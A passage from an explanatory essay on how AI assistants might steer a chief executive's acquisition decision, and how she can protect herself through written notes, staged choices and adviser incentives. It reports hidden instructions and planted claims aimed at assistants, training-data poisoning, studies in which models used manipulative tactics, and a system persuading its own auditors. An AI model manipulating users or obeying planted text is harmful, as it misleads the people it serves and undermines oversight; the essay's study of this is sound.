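The figures for changing sides cover only people who began on the other side. On finance and policy, the conversation changed many more minds than the cards did, but the difference in what people did with their money was smaller, and on policy it could be due to chance. The money also measures something slightly different in the finance task, because participants bet on whatever mix of funds they had chosen. Their bets show how confident they were in that choice, not whether the AI model had steered it.

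The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows how much more a slanted conversation influences people than slanted written information does. A comparison with balanced advice might well have shown a larger effect. The health result is also hard to interpret. The cards on supplements were written as customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, while participants found the AI model repetitive on this topic, perhaps because of its safety training. People may therefore be no harder to steer about health than about money.

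Another group talked to a version explicitly instructed to manipulate, for example by appealing to fear or guilt. In the policy studies, it used such tactics in 30% of its responses, compared with 9% for the version without those instructions. Yet health was the only topic on which it got clearly more people to switch sides than the other version did. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to change someone's view. Checking only for such tactics would therefore miss much of the steering that works.

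In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind described the findings as evidence of how people could misuse AI. That description fits a deployer with a hidden goal, but the findings don't show how many deployers have one, and users have little chance of finding out while system prompts remain private.

### An outsider who plants material

An AI assistant that investigates a company reads news articles, reviews and the company's own publications, and anyone with an interest in the outcome can write some of these. The competitor's owner might publish forecasts that he hopes the chief executive's assistant will find. He might also put instructions to the assistant in a document, hidden from human readers. Someone more patient could spread a claim across many websites, so that it looks well supported when an assistant searches for it, or so that developers include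 it in their next model's training text.

Even a slight change in the assistant's growth assumption could be worth a lot to the seller. If planted forecasts raise it from 2% to 3%, he can sell the company for $40 million to the chief executive, who would otherwise have turned it down.

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect they exist largely to influence AI systems. Researchers disagree about how often assistants repeat the claims, and about whether the cause is the campaign or a lack of other sources on some topics.

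An outsider has less control than a developer or deployer. He cannot read the conversation or adapt to the chief executive's objections, and his material competes with other sources. But he can influence the decision through an adviser that everyone involved believes to be honest. His material can still make the valuation wrong even if the developer sells no advertising and the bank has written a scrupulous system prompt.

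The chief executive probably won't catch the false claim herself once the assistant has restated it. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with how strongly people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### The AI system itself

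If training left an assistant with a tendency to make people rely on it more, it might favour a purchase that would require years of complicated analysis over a simple partnership that the company could run without the assistant. Nobody would have given it this aim, so the chief executive could read its whole system prompt and find nothing wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a more serious version, in which a system with unintended objectives persuades the people who audit it.

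The experiments described so far cannot show whether any assistant has such an aim, because the researchers supplied it. The closest evidence comes from conversations that Akbulut and colleagues generated between Gemini 3 Pro and another model playing the user. Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of responses when instructed to, 22.3% when told only to promote one side, and 1.9% when told to help the user decide. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers counted only eight tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt, so they would have missed an assistant that put a lawsuit in an appendix.

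*CogManip*, a set of tests by Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), covers a wider range of behaviour, including flattery, obfuscation and feigned weakness. The researchers gave 13 AI models private objectives in 1,000 invented situations, such as giving consumer advice or helping someone plan a career. GPT-4o played the user for four turns. It also read each model's private reasoning and replies, and scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10.

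Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 all averaged more than 30 points out of 150. More capable models tended to score higher, but GPT-5.4 scored clearly lower than these four despite being among the most capable. Developers may therefore be able to build a capable assistant that manipulates less. None of the 13,000 conversations contained a flat denial of established facts. The models relied mostly on subtler methods, which a user would find harder to recognise.

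Yue and colleagues also found that the simulated users gave up more of their independence in conversations that scored higher for manipulation. This is weak evidence about people, because a language model may not yield or object in the same situations as a person. *CogManip* therefore measures AI models' attempts at manipulation, not how well those attempts work on people. Developers have begun to test whether their models could lead people to make worse decisions without noticing, and Google DeepMind published results on harmful manipulation in its documentation for Gemini 3 Pro.

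### AI systems against expert persuaders

A dishonest banker can also steer the chief executive, so it matters whether an AI system would do it better. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI model.

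AI models raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Ordinary people raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research, with bonuses for success. Many of them later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI model would have written in their place. Their average rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could be due to chance.

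The AI models seem to have won by writing more, and faster. They wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A chief executive might therefore distrust the conviction they feel after reading a memo with 40 supporting facts, though a long memo can also persuade because it is informative.

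In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI model increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

ChatGPT made no detectable difference to donations in the study by Maier and colleagues. The two experiments differ in several ways, most obviously in that one AI model was instructed to raise money and the other was not. An assistant's ordinary behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what it could do for someone who gave it a goal.

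### Whether people resist

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than commonly believed. On his account, they compare a message with what they already think and consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning. They reject most of what fails these tests, which is why propaganda and advertising usually change few minds. Other sceptics add that attention is scarce, so a persuasive message has little effect if hardly anyone reads it.

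Hackenburg and colleagues provide some support for this view. When they recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. They also acknowledge that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's case for a policy.

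These defences work best against a stranger who sends an unsolicited message. The chief executive went to her assistant for help, so it already has her attention, possibly for weeks. She cannot compare its growth forecast with her own opinion because she has not formed one. She can consider whether the assistant is competent and well-meaning, but if it has served her well on smaller matters, it will pass that test even if someone has since given it a hidden goal. On Mercier's account, we should expect her to listen to a source she has good reason to trust.

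Fading also protects opinions better than it protects decisions. If she signs the contract within a week, she will still own the competitor ten months later, even if the assistant's arguments no longer convince her. Someone who takes a year to decide has more protection, unless she consults the same assistant throughout. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

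The experiments by Sabour and by Salvi come closer to her position because their participants wanted help with a choice, and the effects were large in both. But the assistants were new to the participants, who had no reason to trust them in particular, and choosing a book or an imaginary fitness tracker justifies much less checking than a $40 million purchase. Higher stakes should make people more careful, though the clients of the Canadian financial advisers followed poor advice with their own savings.

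The risk of discovery deters some of the four parties more than others. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so if OpenAI steered all of them towards one product and only one in a thousand noticed, more than a million people could complain. A bank that wrote a hidden goal into the assistant it offers to a few dozen corporate clients would be much less likely to be discovered.

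## Deciding what to hand over and forming a view first

The chief executive cannot easily find out whether someone has given her assistant a hidden goal, or whether training has biased it toward high growth forecasts. But before she consults any adviser, she can limit the damage from either problem by keeping some parts of the decision for herself and writing down what she thinks about them.

### What to keep and what to write down

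The assistant can do much of the work at little risk. If it adds up the competitor's revenue or finds the renewal dates in 200 contracts, someone can check a sample against the originals in an afternoon. But she should decide for herself what she wants to achieve, how much each goal matters and what evidence would be good enough, since she will use these to judge the assistant's advice.

One page of notes can cover this:

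| What she writes | Example | Where it protects her |
|---|---|---|
| The question | What is the best use of $40 million over three years? | The question |
| The options she already knows | Buy, form a partnership, build in-house, do nothing | The options |
| Her criteria and their weights | Return 50%, speed 20%, keeping staff 30% | The weighing |
| A first estimate, with a range | The competitor is worth about $34 million, and probably between $28 million and $42 million | The weighing and, to some extent, the wording |
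| What would change her mind | No purchase if more than one customer in ten left last year | The evidence |

The weights need to be set before the options are scored. Suppose buying the competitor scores 8 out of 10 for return, 9 for speed and 3 for keeping staff, while building in-house scores 6, 4 and 8. With the weights in the table, buying wins by 6.7 to 6.2. If return and keeping staff each counted for 40%, building in-house would win by 6.4 to 6.2. An assistant that proposed the weights after seeing the scores could reach either answer and give good reasons for it.

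The last row matters most when an adviser chooses what to investigate. As in the earlier example of 100 companies, she has to set the standard of evidence first, and she is more likely to keep to it if she writes it down.

The notes protect her least from the influence of the assistant's wording. She can compare an enthusiastic paragraph with her own figure. She can also ask for numbers in a fixed form, such as customers kept and lost out of every 100, but the assistant still chooses everything it says around those numbers.

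She won't have a view on some entries, such as the competitor's long-term growth, and inventing one would not help. Writing "I don't know" there marks a place where the assistant could easily steer her. She can then look up an outside figure, such as the industry's growth over the past 20 years, before she hears the assistant's estimate.

### When the AI system answers first

People rarely say "I don't know" once an AI system can give them an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animation, and everyone could decline to answer. Some participants could also consult an AI model, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every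 time.

In the first experiment, people without the AI model declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with it only 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the model and 9.2% with it, or two-thirds fewer. The model therefore led people to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone, as well as to questions they would have left blank. It also made them much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake averaged 30 out of 100 without the model and 76 with it.

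Financial incentives helped only a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer by saying "I don't know". When the researchers reminded them of this before every question, people with the AI model declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They still lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with half a cent for people without the model, though they could have avoided any loss by declining every time. The effect was about as large when the advice appeared automatically as when people had to ask for it.

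Participants did not know how bad the model was, and trusting a usually reliable source on film trivia is reasonable. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right. A chief executive should also take more care over $40 million than over 10 cents. But if she stops noticing what she does not know, she loses her main reason to look for more evidence.

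People also accept wrong answers they could have checked themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. (In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Some participants could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong one to the others, each with a short explanation.

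In the first of three experiments, people working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to ChatGPT solved 71% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with using a calculator to do a sum, where the person still controls the reasoning.

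In another experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who got neither payment nor feedback. With wrong advice available, they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles, down from 64% without the AI. The chief executive has the incentive to be right, but she won't get the feedback until long after the purchase.

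### Answering before asking

Neither study compared people who had formed a view with people who had not. A more direct test is to make people answer before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of slowing people down. They showed 199 participants photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

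When the AI system picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced one of the three delays. The delays raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI system got 49% of these questions right, so the delays undid only part of the harm. For the full decision, which included the replacement, agreement with wrong suggestions fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the three delays clearly beat the others, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a short wait.

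The delays may also have made people reject good suggestions. Across all questions, people who faced a delay picked the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. The AI system was right on three-quarters of the questions, so these averages imply that people with a delay did about five percentage points worse on those questions (67% against 72%). That loss may be due to chance, but it would explain why the large gain on the other questions made so little difference overall.

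Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three measures of this kind failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also found no previous test of such measures against manipulation in a long conversation, which is the chief executive's situation. People may also stop using the measures. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective ones often frustrated users, which is a good reason to keep the notes to a page.

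Better evidence supports reading some of the original material before the AI system's account of it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. After reading a product description, some participants saw an AI summary of customer reviews and then four actual reviews, while others saw the reviews first. The researchers had edited Amazon's summaries to make favourable and unfavourable versions, so the summary and the reviews often disagreed.

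Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after each step. A summary moved their ratings in its direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. In about 28% of cases, people misjudged what had influenced them, ranking the reviews as more helpful although the summary had changed their rating more.

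The edited summaries were more one-sided than real ones, and nobody actually bought anything. Still, the chief executive can easily copy the order that worked by reading ten of the contracts before she asks for a summary of the competitor's customers. She should pick the contracts at random rather than let the assistant choose her evidence.

### Where a first view fails

An assistant can argue someone out of a view they have already written down. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments and explain their ranking. The data came from real companies, with the names removed, and a sensible investor could have defended any order. Participants then talked to an AI model that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it without regard to the participant's own.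 Afterwards, 47% changed their ranking.

For half of the participants, the AI model tied its arguments to details such as their age, job, income and values. The other half received the same recommendation and evidence without this tailoring. In the tailored group, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% in the other group. On average, the tailored group moved 56% of the way towards the AI model's ranking, and the other group moved 37% of the way. People who heard the tailored arguments felt that the AI model had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as detectably more trustworthy or more likely to be right. Matching its way of speaking to participants' personalities had no reliable effect.

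Some people would probably have changed their ranking after a second look without any AI model, and the experiment had no control group to measure this. That does not affect the comparison between tailored and untailored arguments. The analysts who used Claude Code also often gave up a stated preference when the agent argued against it.

The chief executive can therefore tell the assistant about the company and as little as possible about herself, though this is difficult if it remembers past conversations. She can also wait to share her estimate until the assistant has given its own. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the AI model received each person's ranking and reasons and began by responding to them.

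A first view can also be too hard to change. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. Suppose the chief executive writes down $34 million and an honest assistant correctly values the competitor at $43 million. If she moves a third of the way, she ends up at $37 million and turns down a company that was worth buying at $40 million.

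Confidence in a first answer can lead people to reject good advice as well as bad. In a small exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that those who felt surer of their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI system's, even after accounting for which answer was right. In the experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who were made more concerned about their image followed AI recommendations less often and performed worse. They apparently preferred their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time, to advice they knew was 85% accurate. A chief executive who announces her first estimate to the board may similarly feel that she has to defend it. She would do better to keep it private, or to say what would change her mind when she announces it.

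The notes are useful even if they do not make her more resistant. If she wrote $34 million in March and believes $43 million in May, she can ask which assumptions account for the extra $9 million and check those first. Without the notes, she would have to rely on her memory of what changed her mind, and people in several of these experiments misjudged what had changed theirs. None of the experiments tested using notes this way, but it takes almost no effort to try.

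### How much to rely on the advice

The chief executive still has to decide whether to take advice that may steer her. Suppose she would choose rightly 60% of the time alone, 80% of the time with honest advice and 30% of the time if the assistant steered her. If p is the chance of steering, then with advice:

chance of choosing rightly = 80% × (1 − p) + 30% × p = 80% − 50% × p

This is above 60% as long as p is below 40%, so she should take the advice unless she thinks steering is at least that likely. More generally:

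break-even chance of steering = (honest − alone) ÷ (honest − steered)

We can repeat the calculation with measured figures from Shaw and Nave's first experiment if we count a wrong answer from ChatGPT as steering. People solved 45.8% of the puzzles alone, 71% when ChatGPT was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so the break-even point is an assistant that is wrong about 64% of the time. With an assistant that was wrong half the time, people would still have solved an average of 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% alone. The break-even figure is rough because people might have stopped consulting an assistant that was wrong more than half the time.

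Even advice worth taking can be worth checking. Suppose the right decision would leave the company $10 million better off than the wrong one. If there is a 5% chance that she is being steered, she chooses correctly 77.5% of the time. A check that cuts that chance to 2% raises the figure to 79%. The extra 1.5 percentage points are worth $150,000, so the check is worth paying for if it costs less than that.

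She cannot measure the chance of steering, but she may not need an exact figure. If her guesses run from 1% to 20%, the advice is worth taking across that whole range. How much she should spend on protection does depend on the figure, because removing the risk completely would be worth $50,000 at 1% and $1 million at 20%.

The answer also differs between parts of the decision. She knows the competitor's customers well, so she might judge them correctly 75% of the time on her own. If the other two figures stay the same, the break-even falls to 10%. She might be right about long-term growth only 50% of the time on her own, which raises the break-even to 60%. It makes sense for her to rely on the assistant more where she knows less, but she is also easier to steer there. If steering cut her chance of being right about growth to 10%, the break-even would drop to about 43%.

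Forming a view first may help her resist steering, but it may also make her resist good advice. Suppose it raises her accuracy when steered from 30% to 45%, but lowers her accuracy with honest advice from 80% to 78%. If p is the chance of steering, she then chooses correctly 78% − 33% × p of the time, which is an improvement only if p is above about 12%. If honest advice still works as well as before, forming a view first helps whenever there is any chance of steering. She therefore gains most by using her notes to trace what changed her mind, rather than treating them as a position to defend.

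### Reversible and staged choices

All of these figures assume that a mistake costs $10 million. If the chief executive can arrange the purchase so that a mistake costs $4 million, the same check is worth only $60,000, and the steering she fails to catch does less damage.

She might begin with something she can undo, such as a six-month partnership with the competitor that includes an option to buy it for $40 million afterwards. During those months she would see how many customers stay and whether the two sales teams can work together. At a 5% chance of steering, she makes the wrong choice 22.5% of the time, at an expected cost of $2.25 million. If the partnership revealed half of those mistakes in time to correct them, it would be worth up to about $1.1 million.

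A trial also catches honest errors and provides some of the feedback that large decisions usually lack. If customers leave faster than the assistant predicted, she can see that the forecast was bad without knowing whether the cause was a hidden goal, slanted training data or bad luck.

Delay may also help because the effects of persuasion can fade. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect on people's attitudes had gone within months. Many people act on advice long before then. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by the personal finance company NerdWallet in which one in five Americans who followed financial advice from AI did so immediately, without asking a follow-up question. Even a week between the recommendation and the signature would give the chief executive time to reread her notes without the assistant.

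The competitor's owner may refuse an option, or another buyer may appear during the trial. Some choices, such as closing a factory, can't be tried on a small scale. The assistant could also steer her if it interprets the trial's results. If 8% of customers leave in six months, it could describe this as normal for a merger or as an early warning. She should write down the result that would count as a pass before the partnership begins, for the same reason she wrote down her standard of evidence. Otherwise each stage may make the next harder to refuse, since by then she will have spent money and told her staff to expect a merger.

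### Retained skill and the price of dismissal

The chief executive can always dismiss the assistant, but this protects her only if she can manage without it. Suppose she now puts the chance of steering at 20%. She chooses correctly 70% of the time with the assistant and 60% alone, so dismissing it would lower her accuracy by ten percentage points and cost her $1 million on this decision. If several years of relying on it had reduced her unaided accuracy to 45%, dismissing it would cost $2.5 million. The assistant would seem more valuable only because her own judgment had become worse.

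The break-even chance of steering would also rise, from 40% to 70%. If she then found evidence that steering was 60% likely, she would still do better to keep taking the assistant's advice, because she would choose rightly 50% of the time with it and 45% without it. With her old skill, she could have dismissed the assistant and chosen rightly 60% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that people lose skills in this way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. Shaw and Nave cite research finding that doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies could become worse at diagnosis without it. The chief executive has never bought a company, so she has little skill at it to lose, but her finance team used to build valuations by hand and has more to lose.

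Skill also offers limited protection when people use an AI system. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI system. In one version, when the suggestion was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online.

People may not notice their growing dependence. Writing about software teams, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that teams gradually lose understanding without noticing, partly because AI systems raise people's confidence even when they are wrong. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) argues that each exchange with a personalised assistant improves its model of the user while the user gets less practice. Neither paper measures these effects. But if tailored arguments are more persuasive, as Rahman and colleagues found, an assistant the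 chief executive has used for years could become better at steering her as she becomes less able to do without it.

She can slow this down by making some smaller decisions without the assistant, preferably ones whose results she will soon see. If $200,000 is at stake in such a decision and the chance of steering is 5%, working alone lowers her chance of choosing correctly from 77.5% to 60%, which costs her $35,000 on average. That is worth paying if it keeps the cost of dismissing the assistant at $1 million instead of $2.5 million. Her finance team can also stay in practice by valuing one company a year by hand. But nobody has shown how much practice is enough, and a few small decisions a year may not prepare anyone to judge a $40 million purchase alone.

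## Choosing an adviser whose rewards do not depend on the choice

The chief executive's notes give her something to compare advice with, but they don't change what her advisers want. Before hiring an adviser, she can find out what he would gain from each option on her list. If he earns the same whatever she decides, he has less reason to steer her, although he can still be wrong.

### What an adviser gains from each option

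Asking a banker whether he has a conflict of interest will not tell her much, because he may sincerely think he has none. She learns more by asking for amounts. Suppose he offers to work for either a flat fee of $300,000 or a commission of 2% of the price:

| Her decision | He earns with the flat fee | He earns with the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the competitor for $40 million | $300,000 | $800,000 |
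| Buy it for $37.5 million | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Form a partnership | $300,000 | $0 |
| Build in-house or do nothing | $300,000 | $0 |

The commission gives him only a small incentive to favor a high price, since he gains $50,000 if she pays $2.5 million more. But he loses at least $750,000 if she doesn't buy, so she has more reason to trust him on the price than on whether to buy at all.

A flat fee removes that pressure, but the banker then earns as much for a day's work on the accounts as for a month's. The fee also does not make him neutral if his bank hopes to profit later by lending her the $40 million or advising on the merger. She should therefore ask about future business, and about payments from anyone else, including the competitor's owner.

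A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put the client's interest ahead of one's own. It leaves the banker's fee unchanged but limits what he may do to earn it, which deters him from giving advice he knows is bad. It does less to prevent sincere mistakes like those of the Canadian financial advisers.

With an AI assistant, she needs to know who earns money from its answers and what its training rewarded. A fixed subscription resembles a flat fee, since the developer earns the same whether or not she buys the competitor. Usage-based charges give the developer a small incentive to make analyses longer, and advertising or referral payments can work like commissions. She can ask the supplier to state in writing whether anyone pays to influence the assistant's recommendations and what the system prompt contains.

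An assistant's training signal is harder to investigate than its developer's income. If the developer trained the assistant on users' ratings, it learned to please users, even if the developer's income does not depend on what they choose. A user can ask the assistant how it was trained, but it may not have accurate information about this.

### Disclosing a conflict

If the banker admits that he will earn $800,000 from her purchase, she can allow for his bias. But he may also exaggerate more once he has warned her, as advisers did in an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's doctoral thesis of the same name describes the experiment in full.

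The 147 participants were students who acted as advisers or clients. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Clients saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Clients always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the client guessed accurately, while others earned more when the client guessed too high. For one group, a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed this conflict of interest. The jars held $18.16 on average.

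| What the adviser earned more for | Adviser's private estimate | Advice | Client's guess | Client's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but clients discounted it by only about $2.50 more than they did without disclosure. Their average guess was almost exactly right because people tended to underestimate the jars, and the exaggerated advice offset this. Individual guesses, however, were further from the truth than without disclosure. Clients earned less per round with disclosure ($1.25 against $1.59) and advisers earned more ($1.86 against $1.50), though both differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

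Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may expect clients to discount what they hear, and raise their figures to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both mechanisms in further experiments.

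Clients discount advice too little partly because a number influences people even when they know it is unreliable. In an unpublished study that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. The researchers warned some of them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, or an artificially low one. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' estimates, and the warnings made no significant difference.

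The coin jars were an unusually hard test, because clients knew so little that discounting the advice could make their estimates less accurate. In a follow-up, Cain and his colleagues asked 261 people to estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Clients received a photograph, a map and details of each house, and kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers with a conflict had to write out the disclosure by hand. This time clients did discount the advice significantly, and doing so tended to make their estimates more accurate, but disclosure had similar effects on what people earned to those in the first experiment.

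*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews other experiments, in which disclosure did reduce bias when advisers could build a reputation, when clients could punish them, or when advisers worked under a norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically clear who was lying. Advisers often knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so advice outside it had to be deliberately wrong. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection seems fair. The chief executive's banker has much more leeway, since he can defend growth of either 2% or 3%.

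Competition may protect clients better than disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is less help to someone who buys one company in her career and will probably never hire the same banker twice.

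Disclosure can also pressure a client to follow advice she distrusts, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. Cain and Banker report that this pressure eases when she can decide in private. The pressure should be weaker with an AI assistant, since ignoring its advice insults nobody. An AI model may also exaggerate more predictably than a person, as the models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly did, which would make its bias easier to correct for.

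A disclosure is most useful to the chief executive before she has heard any advice. If she learns then that a banker earns nothing unless she buys the company, she can hire someone else, which is easier than working out afterwards how much to take off his valuation.

### Why paying for accuracy is not enough

She might instead pay the adviser for accurate forecasts. If he cannot influence what happens, this works well. A common method scores him as follows, where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

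score = 1 − (forecast − result)²

Suppose an adviser is scored on his forecasts and thinks an event is 60% likely. A forecast of 60% scores 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so he expects a score of 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64, or 0.76. Any other forecast would lower his expected score. Economists call such a scoring rule strictly proper, meaning that an adviser expects the highest score only when he reports exactly what he believes.

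But the chief executive will use his forecasts to decide what to do. Suppose that buying the competitor (option A) would succeed 60% of the time and building the product in-house (option B) only 10% of the time. She will take whichever option he rates higher and score his forecast for it against the result. If he is honest, she chooses A and his expected score is 0.76. If he reports 5% for A and the true 10% for B, she chooses B. His expected score is then 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.91, because B's failure is easy to predict. His false report about A doesn't lower his score because she never tries A.

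If success is worth $10 million, she loses $5 million on average. Nothing in his record looks wrong, because he forecast a 10% chance of success for B, and B usually fails. With this score, he would rather she take any option with less than a 40% chance of success than take A.

An adviser can also gain by steering the person he advises towards an option whose forecast he can correct. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Earlier forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of a profit and wind two-fifths. An expert, who is paid for improving the forecast for whichever option the company chooses, knows that solar's real chance is one-third. If he says only that, the company chooses wind, where he has nothing to correct, and he earns nothing. He does better by also claiming that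 wind has no chance. The company then chooses solar and pays him for lowering solar's forecast.

The banker in these examples has no commission and no preference between the options. Paying him for accuracy gave him one.

### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues show that the company can restore honesty by giving every option some chance of being the one it tries and dividing each score by that chance. They compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each test. If he might mark any question, and the ones he is less likely to mark count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

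Suppose the chief executive takes the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. She divides the adviser's score by 0.95 if she took the likely option and by 0.05 if she took the unlikely one. The chances cancel out, so he expects the same total as if she tried both:

- If he is honest, he expects 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67.
- If he reports A as 5%, his expected score for A falls by (0.60 − 0.05)², to about 0.46, and his total to about 1.37.

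One time in 20, she would have to build in-house even when she believes that has a 10% chance of success and buying has a 60% chance. On average this costs her 5% × 50% × $10 million, or $250,000. She would also have to persuade her board to follow a random draw instead of the forecast, and the adviser would have to believe that she would do so.

She can lower the chance of taking the unlikely option, but then she must promise him a larger payment if she takes it. If a score of 1 is worth $10,000 and the chance is 5%, he earns about $182,000 on average when she takes that option. If she lowers the chance to one in 1,000, her expected cost falls to $5,000, but his average payment when she takes the option rises to $9.1 million. Randomising is more practical for a company that makes thousands of small choices, such as which version of a web page to show, than for one making a single $40 million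 purchase.

Economists have proposed ways to avoid this problem. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring experts on something observable that is related to the outcome but unaffected by the decision. The chief executive could score her adviser on the competitor's sales next quarter, before any purchase goes through. This works only to the extent that those sales indicate whether the purchase would succeed. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, so that one can gain by revealing an option that another has hidden.

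When an adviser already has a stake in the decision, *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating him for what he loses if it goes against him. If the banker earns $800,000 when she buys, she would pay him $800,000 when she does not, and could then add a payment for accuracy. She would need to know his whole stake, and hiring someone on a flat fee would usually be cheaper.

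### Giving the adviser a share

A client can make the adviser want what she wants instead of trying to make him indifferent to the choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* examines how to pay an expert who recommends one option and predicts its result, when the client always follows the recommendation. It proves that every payment scheme that gives the expert no reason to mislead the client amounts to giving or selling him shares in her project.

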